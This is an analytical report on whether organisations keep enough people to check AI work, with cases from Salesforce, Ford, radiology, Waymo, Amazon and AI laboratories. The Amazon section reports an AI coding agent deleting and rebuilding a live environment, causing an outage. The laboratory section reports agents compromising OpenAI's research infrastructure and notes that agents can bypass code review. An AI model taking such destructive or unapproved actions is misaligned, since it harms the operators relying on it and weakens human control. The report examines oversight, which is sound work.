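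ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that AI agents had by then handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, and people had handled about the same number. If 9,000 people had handled all three million, each would have had roughly 333 conversations. With AI handling half, 5,000 people would have roughly 300 each. The remaining staff would have slightly fewer conversations than before, but probably harder ones, because the AI passes complex cases to people, according to ChannelNews' *Salesforce Cuts 4,000 Jobs As AI Agents Take Centre Stage*.

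This estimate includes no time for checking the conversations that the AI completes alone. If people read a tenth of them, the sampling rate that the EDPS checklist gives as an example, they would have to read 150,000 conversations, or 30 for each remaining employee. If reading a conversation took as long as having one, checking would add about 10% to their work and bring it to the equivalent of 330 conversations each, almost exactly the old load. On Benioff's figures, Salesforce could therefore do this much checking with 5,000 people. He didn't say whether it does when he gave those figures.

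Benioff offered satisfaction scores instead, which Mitchell reports were "nearly identical" for AI and people. This is weak evidence that the AI is as accurate as people. The AI probably gets easier questions, so its scores should be higher if it answers them equally well. Customers also often rate an answer before they have found out whether it was right. And Salesforce sells Agentforce, the AI system it used, so Benioff had a commercial reason to present the cut as a success.

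A year later, Salesforce listed 133 more job cuts, mostly in engineering, in an August 2026 filing that did not mention AI, according to AlgeriaTech, a small news site. The company has not rehired, but this doesn't prove that its support staff can oversee the AI, because a firm reverses a cut only if it notices a problem and cares about it.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Three claims about Ford that newspapers around the world reported in June 2026 need correcting: that it replaced experienced engineers with AI, that it found quality suffered, and that it rehired 350 of those engineers.

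Ford added more than 350 specialists, but only some of them were rehired. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) explains below its headline that the 350 were rehired, newly hired or promoted. Ford later said that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", in a statement printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Bussewitz's Associated Press article, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (2026), says "hired or promoted". Some of the group were certainly former employees, but Ford has not said how many. Promotions give existing staff more authority and perhaps more time for oversight, but they don't add people.

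Second, Ford probably did not lose its experienced engineers through AI cuts. The Next Web reports that Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, was vague about why they left. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. Other Detroit carmakers also shrank over that period, which began well before companies could use today's AI to do engineering. Rosenholtz suggests that Ford may have let people go in favour of AI, but offers no evidence beyond the sequence of events.

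Poon did admit that Ford had mistakenly thought it could feed its design requirements into AI and get a high-quality product, and that it had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Ford had treated AI as a substitute for expertise, whether or not it had dismissed anyone for that reason. According to The Next Web, experienced people had left before passing on what they knew, and the automated tools then amplified poor inputs instead of catching flaws.

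Of the four cases, the veterans' current work at Ford comes closest to human oversight. A Ford representative told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, that they act as "internal auditors". They run mandatory weekly reviews in which engineers look for possible failures in a design before it reaches the factory. They also reprogram AI tools that work badly and train younger colleagues. Ford has not said how many faults they find, or whether they can stop a design when a project manager wants to proceed.

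Ford's factories use AI in nearly the opposite way, to check people's work. A vision system with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants looks at hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator if something seems wrong. The operator then decides what to do. This is sensible for faults the cameras detect, but if they miss a loose hose, the operator gets no alert and has no particular reason to look again.

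It is hard to tell whether the 350 veterans improved the quality of Ford's cars. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, which counts the problems that owners report in the first 90 days. But by late June 2026 it had also issued 51 recalls that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than twice as many recalls as any other manufacturer. Recalls often concern older cars, so they don't contradict the survey result, and Ford expects them to fall later. Even if they do, it will be hard to credit the veterans, because Ford also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing teams in 2023, created a 40-person team for software quality and added more than 100,000 automated tests.

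Rosenholtz argues that the veterans are only training their replacements. Ford has not described the jobs as temporary, though its chief executive, Jim Farley, has said that AI will replace half of white-collar workers in the United States. Ford's ability to check its AI after the veterans retire may depend on whether the younger engineers in those weekly reviews learn to judge designs for themselves.

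### Content moderators and the EU's published figures

Companies in the cases above chose which numbers to give, but social media platforms in the EU have less choice. The Digital Services Act, an EU law that has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires them to report twice a year on how they moderate content. Each report must give the number of human moderators for each official EU language, the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and how often the platform reversed a decision after a user complained. These figures cover competent people, errors and overrides, which the Klarna and Salesforce figures do not.

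The law also bars platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the process. It does not specify how many staff are needed or how long they must spend on each complaint.

X, formerly Twitter, counted 2,294 moderators in its first report, in 2023. When the European Commission demanded more information from X in May 2024, it noted that the company's next report showed almost 20% fewer moderators and that coverage had shrunk from eleven EU languages to seven. The loss of languages may be more serious than the fall in staff. X's first report listed only one moderator for some languages, including Polish and Dutch, so a single departure could leave a language with no moderator while barely changing the total.

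X is an imperfect example of replacing staff with AI, because its owner, Elon Musk, had been cutting staff of all kinds since he bought the company in 2022. TikTok's stated plans are a better example. In August 2025 it told moderation staff in London that several hundred jobs were at risk, as it moved work to other European offices and outside contractors and made more use of AI. It said automated systems already removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't show how many of the removals were correct.

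A platform's successive reports are hard to compare because, until 2025, each platform could choose its own format and, largely, its own definition of an error. Suppose software wrongly removes 100,000 posts, and 10,000 of the people affected complain and win. A platform that counts only successful complaints will report a tenth of the true errors. If it then makes complaining more difficult, its published error rate will fall. Moderator counts are also hard to compare, since someone who speaks three languages can be counted under each of them, and a contractor's employee may cover several countries at once.

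A common EU template has applied to data collected since July 2025, which should make later reports easier to compare. Judging whether a platform's oversight had worsened would require the number of moderators working in a given language, the number of automated decisions in that language, and the error rate in a random sample of those decisions checked by people. If the number of moderators fell while that error rate held steady, that would be good evidence that the AI could do the work. If successful complaints fell along with the number of moderators, either the AI could have improved or there could be fewer people to admit its mistakes.

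### What surveys of rehiring and regret measure

Individual cases can't show how common reversals are. Bussewitz says this is hard to know, partly because companies don't always announce reversals. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, told her that reversals were now happening "in real time", but this was an observation, not a survey result. Several surveys give percentages, but news reports often quote them without saying what they are percentages of.

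Sources disagree on what share of employers eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back. Robert Half, a recruitment firm, surveyed more than 2,000 hiring managers. Its *The AI hiring paradox* gives the figure as "3 in 10 employers", which, read literally, is a share of all employers. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) similarly gives 29% of surveyed companies. But IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy*, citing CNBC, gives 32% of the managers who had eliminated roles mainly because of AI. The TechSpot and IBISWorld articles both report 44% for finance, so they probably describe the same survey. The 32% could be a mix-up, because TechSpot gives that figure for technology companies alone.

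It makes a large difference whether the percentages are of all managers or only of those who cut jobs because of AI. Suppose 400 of 2,000 managers, or 20%, had made such cuts. If 32% of those 400 restored some of the jobs, that would be 128 people, or about 6% of the sample. But 29% of all managers would be 580 people, which is more than the 400 who made cuts. The literal reading, 29% of all managers, can be right only if at least 29% of employers cut jobs because of AI. The US Census Bureau found AI-related falls in employment at only 2% of firms, though most of those firms were small.

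HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports that in Robert Half's Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers, 34% "of employers who cut jobs" during early AI adoption had restored the same or very similar positions. This makes it more likely that the US result also counts only employers that cut jobs. Robert Half's wording doesn't say so, but the US result still isn't a reliable measure of how many American employers overall changed their minds. Robert Half also earns money when companies hire.

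The Canadian survey is unusual in asking about something close to oversight. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 38% of managers who restored positions did so because AI needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. Just as many cited growing business demand. Headlines focus on the roughly one-third of job-cutting employers that later restored positions. If both percentages are right, about 13% of the Canadian employers that cut jobs restored some for the sake of oversight, which is a real effect but much smaller than the headlines suggest. The survey also doesn't show how much checking the restored staff do.

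Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior business leaders in 2025. Of the 39% who had cut jobs because of AI, 55% said it was the wrong decision, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, according to Canadian HR Reporter. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Forrester as also reporting that 55% of employers regret such layoffs, but gives no sample size or survey question. Forrester may have taken the figure from Orgvue, so the two should count as one piece of evidence until it is clear that Forrester surveyed a separate group of employers.

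Forrester's other well-known figure, that half of AI layoffs will be quietly reversed, is a forecast. So is Gartner's claim that half of the companies that cut customer-service jobs because of AI will refill them under new titles by 2027. Only 20% of the 321 customer-service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount, according to TechSpot. If both the survey and Gartner's forecast are right, about one service department in ten will have cut staff and then rehired.

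The highest rehiring rate comes from Careerminds, which helps companies manage layoffs. It polled 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports that, among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 33% had already refilled between a quarter and a half of the jobs and 36% had refilled more than half. This is twice Robert Half's Canadian rate. The two samples differ in country and profession, and human resources professionals may remember rehiring better than managers in other departments.

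These percentages don't show whether returning employees regained their former authority. The questions concern positions, and a company can fill a restored position with a different person. Stan reports that Forrester expects many jobs to return offshore or at much lower pay. A new employee abroad may be capable but won't know firsthand how the company decided such cases before it had AI. Beaumont told Bussewitz that many people don't want to return to an employer that laid them off, which also reduces the expertise a firm can recover.

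In the same article, Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, suggests that someone returning to a retail company could offer to audit its chatbot's conversations with customers and recommend improvements. This would give her more power over the AI than she had before she left, but individual workers would have to negotiate such a role for themselves.

Regret is also a poor measure of oversight because companies can regret a layoff for many reasons, such as rising demand, customers wanting to talk to a person, or the best employees leaving with the rest. Managers may also be content with a cut that left nobody checking the AI if its errors affect customers who don't complain.

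## What happened to oversight in firms that used AI to produce more?

Firms that use AI to increase output often keep their staff or hire more people, but those people don't necessarily check the AI. Of these cases, hospitals have the best record of checking, because radiologists still read the scans that AI analyses. Ingka, the largest operator of IKEA stores, retrained thousands of call-centre workers for sales after a chatbot took over routine queries. Waymo's remote staff help its driverless taxis only on request. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, cut some of the contractors who worked on its courses.

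The table puts the five questions from the previous section to these four organisations.

| | Ingka | Mayo Clinic | Waymo | Duolingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goal did it state? | More remote sales, and new jobs | "Make us better" | A larger service | More courses, with AI doing some contractors' work |
| How did staff change? | 8,500 call-centre workers retrained | Radiologists up 55% since 2016, to more than 400 | About 70 remote assistants on duty, with no later figure | Fewer contractors, more employees |
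| How did volume change? | Chatbot's share of queries up from 47% to 74% | Not stated | About 3,000 cars in February 2026, 4,000 in October | 148 new courses in about a year |
| Who can check the AI? | Staff who take the complex queries | Radiologists, and a 40-person AI team | Remote assistants, when a car sends a request | Remaining course staff |
| Who says so? | Ingka's managers and the trade press | The department's doctors | The company, and unnamed sources for the growth plan | The chief executive and an anonymous former contractor |

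### Ingka's retrained call-centre staff

Ingka launched its chatbot, Billie, in 2021. Cyprus Mail's *Ikea bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023) reports that over the next two years Billie handled 47% of customers' queries to call centres, and Ingka trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers. Customers in Britain could pay £25 for a video call and a list of suggested products. When a reporter asked whether AI would reduce headcount, Ulrika Biesert, Ingka's head of people and culture, replied, "That's not what we're seeing right now", according to Inside Retail's article of the same title.

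It is less clear that Ingka sold more as a result. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* puts revenue from remote customer meetings at €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year, or 3.3% of Ingka's sales, with a target of 10% by 2028. CX Today, a customer-service news site, gives €1.25 billion for the most recent year, up from €1.08 billion. The two sources may not count the same thing, since one refers to a sales channel and the other to sales centres. If they do, remote sales fell after 2022 and have not fully recovered.

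Press coverage of the retraining doesn't mention anyone who reads samples of Billie's conversations or can correct its answers. CX Today reports that the retrained staff now handle complex service queries and sell design advice. Staff who take the complex queries will hear about some of Billie's mistakes, because a customer who got a wrong answer may call back. Design advisers have moved to other work and have no reason to see what Billie told someone else about a refund.

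Billie's share of queries has since risen to 74%, according to a Fortune figure that CX Today cites. These figures imply that the share reaching a person fell from 53% to 26%. If the total number of queries stayed the same, staff now get about half as much practice answering customers' questions. This is a rough estimate, because Cyprus Mail describes the 47% as a share of queries to call centres, while CX Today describes it as a share of customers who used the chatbot.

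Ingka kept thousands of employees who have answered these queries themselves and could return to the phones if Billie failed. Klarna, which used outsourced agents, may lack such a reserve. Ingka's employees could also check Billie's work in little time. If each of the 8,500 spent one hour a month reading conversations, at three minutes each, they would read 170,000 a month. Retraining gave Ingka the capacity for this, but it would still have to assign employees the time.

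### Radiology departments that grew

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, responded by setting up a team to assess the technology. The department's chair, Matthew Callstrom, told the New York Times that the first goal was to use AI "to make us better" (Lohr 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). The department has since grown by 55%, from about 260 radiologists to more than 400. Another 40 people, including software engineers and data analysts, develop AI tools for it.

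One of those tools measures the volume of a patient's kidneys. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist who used to do this largely by hand, helped design the program and checked its measurements. The program saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination. She can recognise a wrong measurement because she has done so many measurements herself, and she told Lohr that she does not give up "interpretive conclusions" to the technology. Few of the workers in the other cases have this much say over the AI they use.

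The growth in staff is weaker evidence. Lohr doesn't report how many scans the department reads, so the time available for each could have risen or fallen. Mayo also isn't typical. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the number of practising radiologists in the United States grew by only 12% between 2010 and 2025, and stayed at around 11 per 100,000 people. Mayo probably hired so many because it had more patients to treat, and might have hired them without AI.

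AI can also add to radiologists' work. Moriarity, a radiologist who runs a practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, said current tools force him to make more decisions every day because of false positives and invented findings, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said the tools' overall accuracy met expectations. If a hospital hires more radiologists and also buys tools that each need checking, it increases both its capacity for oversight and the amount of oversight it needs.

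*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an academic hospital system that introduced AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The AI moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue and highlights the suspect area, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. The total number of these scans rose by 16%, while the monthly number per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. If the two figures cover the same periods, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. The hospitals need not have dismissed anyone, since ten scans a month are a small part of a radiologist's job.

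Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in its first year and 12% in its second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or started to defer to the AI, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which makes a large increase in dangerous errors unlikely, but a needless course of blood thinners would rarely be fatal. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis also held steady at 3.6 hours. Most of that is presumably waiting, so it doesn't show whether radiologists looked at each scan for as long as before.

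Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Two patients at the same hospital could therefore get very different amounts of human checking, depending on which radiologist was on duty.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether one radiologist with AI support was enough for most women. It is the strongest study of reduced human checking among these cases because it randomly assigned women to the two procedures.

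*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which an AI system gave one group's mammograms risk scores from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the AI's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

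The table combines those results with the follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
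| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was also lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 18%. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without it. On this evidence, a service can remove almost half of its human checks and become more accurate.

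The trial kept at least one human reader for every scan, and the readers used their own judgment. They were supposed to call women back for more tests if their scans were in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the AI's finding was obviously false. They called back only 38.9% of these women, about 255 out of 655. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to keep the final decision, because recalling everyone the AI flagged would have caused many more false alarms.

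Both groups in MASAI were the same size, so the trial did not expand output. But at 1.15 readings per woman, the 109,692 readings in the comparison group would have covered about 95,000 women instead of 52,872. A hospital could therefore screen about 80% more women with the same radiologists, or screen the same number of women in little more than half the reading time. Either way, at least one radiologist would read each mammogram. Jessie Gommers, who led the follow-up, suggested to AJMC, a health-care publication, that radiologists could spend the saved time on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

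Other services should be careful about copying this approach. Hernström and colleagues counted readings but not the time they took, and a reading with AI marks could take longer. Only sixteen radiologists took part, and fourteen had more than five years' experience of reading mammograms. They had learned to do so without AI, so the trial can't show how well radiologists who train with it would perform. It also had no group with one radiologist and no AI, or with AI alone, so it can't show how many of the cancers were detected because of the remaining radiologist. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

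### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's fleet grew by about a third between February and October 2026, to roughly 4,000 cars, and Stumpf reports that the company aims for 8,000 by the end of the year. The latest available figure for its remote assistants is from February, when 70 were on duty, or one for every 43 cars. If that number has not changed, there is now one for every 57, and Waymo would need about 93 on duty to restore the old ratio. It may well have hired enough people to do that, but no one outside the company can tell without a newer staffing figure.

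*Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, had 1.5 workers for each car. That figure probably counts everyone on the operations staff, while Waymo's counts only remote assistants on duty at one moment, so comparing the two would overstate the progress. Staffing one post around the clock takes about four full-time employees, so Waymo's 70 posts require nearly 300 people, or one for every ten cars. Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If that figure also counts only people on duty, Waymo's assistants each cover two to three times as many cars as Cruise's did.

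Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo says its cars give more than 400,000 rides a week. By this rough estimate, assistants have at most 1.8 minutes per ride, or an hour for every 340 miles of driving. Most rides presumably need no help, and a few need a great deal.

Waymo's remote assistants don't steer the cars. When a car requests help, they give advice, which the driving system "can decide to use or reject", so they lack an overseer's usual power to override the AI system. A specialised team in the United States coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions. In rare cases, staff in the United States can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo told the Senate that it had never done this except in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote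 assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, Hawkins reports in The Verge, so only around 35 of those on duty are in the United States, where staff have these additional powers.

This arrangement works when a car's software detects that it is uncertain. It can't catch an error when the software is confident, because the car doesn't request help. In late 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled its software that December. Engineers who can change the software of every car have far more power over the fleet than the assistants do, but in this case people outside the company helped draw attention to the problem.

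Other operators may do better or worse. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that safety practices varied across the industry, and no common rule sets how many assistants a company needs as its fleet grows.

### Duolingo's new courses and departing contractors

Duolingo does not clearly fit either goal. At the end of 2023 it stopped working with about 10% of its contractors and told reporters that AI was part of the reason. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote in a memo to staff that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and that teams would get more people only if they could not automate more of their work. Two days after the memo became public, Duolingo announced 148 new courses made with the help of AI in about a year, whereas its first 100 had taken about 12 years.

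Meanwhile, Duolingo's own workforce grew from about 720 full-time employees at the end of 2023 to about 830 a year later. After a public backlash, Von Ahn said that he did not see AI as replacing what employees do and that hiring was continuing at the same speed. Duolingo would be classed as a firm that expands if only employees were counted, and as one that cuts staff if only contractors were. It probably did some of each.

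The contractors matter for oversight because many were translators and writers who could tell whether a sentence sounded natural. An anonymous former contractor wrote on Reddit that Duolingo had kept a couple of people on each team to check the AI's output. This account is plausible, and would mean that a few of the people who once wrote the material now approve it. Even if Duolingo had made only the first 10% cut, contractors' time per course would have fallen by more than half once the number of courses more than doubled.

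Duolingo built the new courses by adapting shared material for speakers of many languages. Reviewers can correct the shared material once instead of separately in each course, but any mistake they miss appears in every course that uses it, and someone still has to check each adaptation. Learners can report errors in the app, but a beginner in Korean is unlikely to notice that a Korean sentence is wrong.

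Von Ahn's memo said openly that the company would rather move quickly and accept "occasional small hits on quality" than wait for the technology to be perfect. That may be a reasonable choice for a language app, where a clumsy sentence does little harm. The memo also shows that a firm can knowingly accept less checking in pursuit of growth.

### Growth goals and validation rules in McKinsey's survey

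The closest thing to a direct comparison across many firms is a survey in which McKinsey asked about both growth and human checking. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 1,993 people, collected in June and July 2025. Only 109 of them were high performers, the group that credits AI with at least 5% of operating profit. The table compares them with the other respondents (about 1,640) whose organisations used AI.

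| | High performers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency is an objective | 84% | 80% |
| Growth is an objective | 82% | 50% |
| Innovation is an objective | 79% | 50% |
| Has defined processes for when people must validate AI output | 65% | 23% |

The gap of 42 percentage points in validation rules between high performers and other respondents is too large to be sampling error, even with only 109 high performers. It doesn't show that firms aiming for growth keep more human oversight, because the survey divides firms by profit, not by goal. About 910 respondents had growth as an objective, and only around 90 of them were high performers. The other 820 were in the group where 23% had validation rules.

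If a growth objective made no difference to validation rules within either group, 27% of all respondents with a growth objective would have such rules, against 24% of those without one. The published figures are therefore compatible with almost no link between the goal and the rules, but also with a strong one. McKinsey could show which is right by publishing the percentages of firms with and without a growth objective that have validation rules.

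Even a strong link would not show that the goal causes the oversight. Profitable firms can better afford reviewers. Firms that use AI for riskier work also need more of them, and Sukharevsky points out that high performers report more negative consequences from AI than others, probably because they use it in more critical settings. Well-run firms may simply do more of everything. All the management practices that McKinsey tested were associated with more value from AI, including several with no obvious connection to oversight, such as a clear plan for AI projects.

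The firms' own staff also supplied the answers, and nobody checked them. A manager who believes AI has succeeded may overstate both the profit it brings and the care the firm takes. A firm with a defined validation process may not give anyone time to follow it, and the process could require checking only one output in a thousand. McKinsey also sells advice on becoming a high performer, including on practices the survey recommends, so it has an interest in finding that they work.

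More than four-fifths of high performers also wanted efficiency, and they were more likely than others to expect AI to change their headcount substantially, in either direction, so they are not a clean example of expanding firms. The following year's survey also covered human checking, and McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI* lists it among the practices that high performers combine. This repeats the association in a new sample but does not separate growth from profit.

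## Who checks AI's work in software firms and AI laboratories?

Software firms had a routine for checking work long before AI arrived. A colleague of the programmer reads each code change before it goes into the product, and the firm records who approved it. Software is also one of the fields where AI produces the most work to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

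### How code review works

A programmer makes a change on a separate copy of the code and submits it as a "pull request", which shows the lines she added and removed. Automated tests run the new code and flag anything that fails. A colleague then reads the change, asks questions or requests corrections, and approves it. The programmer merges it into the main code, and the firm releases the new version, often to a small share of users first so it can undo the release if something breaks.

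Human approval partly serves to spread knowledge of the code. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and a 2014 study in which participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release. A reviewer who understands a change may be able to fix it after its author has left the firm.

AI agents, which write, run and edit code with little supervision, give people more to check at nearly every step. They submit more changes and often write the tests too, so an agent that has misunderstood the task can put the same mistake in the code and the tests. AI tools also comment on other people's changes, which helps, but someone has to decide which comments matter. An agent with permission to run commands can also bypass code review by altering a live system directly, without a pull request. This reportedly happened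 at Amazon in December 2025.

### Amazon's job cuts and outages

Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, together about a tenth of its corporate workforce. In June 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told employees that he expected AI to shrink that workforce over the next few years. But after the October announcement, he told investors that neither money nor AI was driving the cuts, at least for now. He attributed them to culture, saying that Amazon had built up too many layers of management. His June statement implies that Amazon had a goal of cutting staff, but his later explanation suggests it may not have.

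Whatever the reason, the cuts included people who could review code. CNBC found that engineers made up nearly 40% of about 4,700 job cuts listed in filings to four American states. Those filings cover only a third of the October cuts, so engineers' share of all the cuts could be quite different.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. An engineer can meet this target without reading what the tool writes, much as Robodebt's reviewers met theirs by approving debt notices.

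In mid-December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and could make the change without the approval normally required from a second person.

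Amazon called the outage user error. It said that the engineer had broader access than intended, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with another tool or by hand. This is a reasonable account of the cause, since a second approver could have stopped a bad command from a person or an AI, but it is a weaker defence of Amazon's oversight, because the company decides how much access each engineer and agent gets. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems. The job cuts may have had nothing to do with the outage, since a fully staffed team can also lack an approval rule.

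Amazon's shopping site then had several outages in early March 2026, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Some engineers told the newspaper that they were dealing with more urgent incidents because of the job cuts.

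Amazon disputed much of this. It said only one of the incidents involved AI, and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal page. Amazon also denied the job cuts had led to more outages. If Amazon is right, the reported sign-off rule could have prevented one of the March incidents at most. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the company's incident records.

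The rule would also take up much of senior engineers' time. Suppose a senior engineer works with eight junior colleagues who each submit five AI-assisted changes a week, and she needs 20 minutes to read each change. She would spend about 13 hours a week on sign-offs. If AI doubled the number of changes, she would need almost 27 hours, and she would probably start approving some without reading them. A firm that has cut its senior engineers would reach that point sooner.

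### Laboratories that hire while AI writes the code

AI laboratories clearly aim to expand output. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code until early 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

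Hiring more engineers doesn't reduce the amount of review each one has to do if the new engineers also produce eight times as much code as in 2024. Suppose an engineer spent four hours a week that year reading her colleagues' changes. If a person still had to read every line at the same speed, she would now need 32 hours, however many colleagues she had. The true figure is probably lower. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and staff in a March 2026 poll put their own output at about four times what it would be without AI, which would still mean 16 hours of review a week.

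Some of this code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for the study *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They said that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude, the company's AI model. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Reading each fix for ten minutes would have taken her more than three working weeks.

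More than half of the engineers in the 2025 study said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. The engineers preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check or mattered little. Some worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude.

Anthropic reports that by 2026 its staff were correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less often. The rate had fallen steadily for a year, even on the hardest tasks, and Anthropic treats this as evidence that the code works. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But another copy of Claude judges success, and it counts a session as successful only if the person did not need to correct anything. Engineers would also make fewer corrections if they had stopped checking the work closely.

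People at OpenAI often intervene in their agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Following a tenth of that activity as it happened would take a researcher about two and a half hours a day.

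Colleagues may also see less of each other's work. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer questions in a main channel for technical help, and one team had stopped holding drop-in sessions because attendance was falling. Asking colleagues for less help saves time, but a colleague who helps to fix an experiment might also notice another problem with it. An employee quoted by Anthropic said small favours between colleagues create "a little mutual awareness" that disappears when people ask Claude instead.

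Managers can still stop the work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI could do this without anyone reading every line of the agents' code, but it acted only after the agents had done something serious enough to be noticed.

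### How much AI-written code do people read?

In their accounts of their own work, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports what share of AI-written code a person has read. Bodkin and colleagues say that no laboratory building the most advanced models has published any measure of whether people understand what its agents produce.

Employees' accounts suggest that people are checking a smaller share of AI's work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that automatic reviews do most of the checking at Anthropic and people step in only for exceptions. These are the views of two people, and Selsam was writing about the risks of AI, so he may have chosen a striking example.

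It is also unclear whether review already limits how fast the laboratories can work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. Anthropic is more tentative when its own account discusses the future of its work, saying that review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

The best figures come from open-source projects, where anyone can see who reviewed a change. Bodkin and colleagues studied repositories belonging to 224 AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026.

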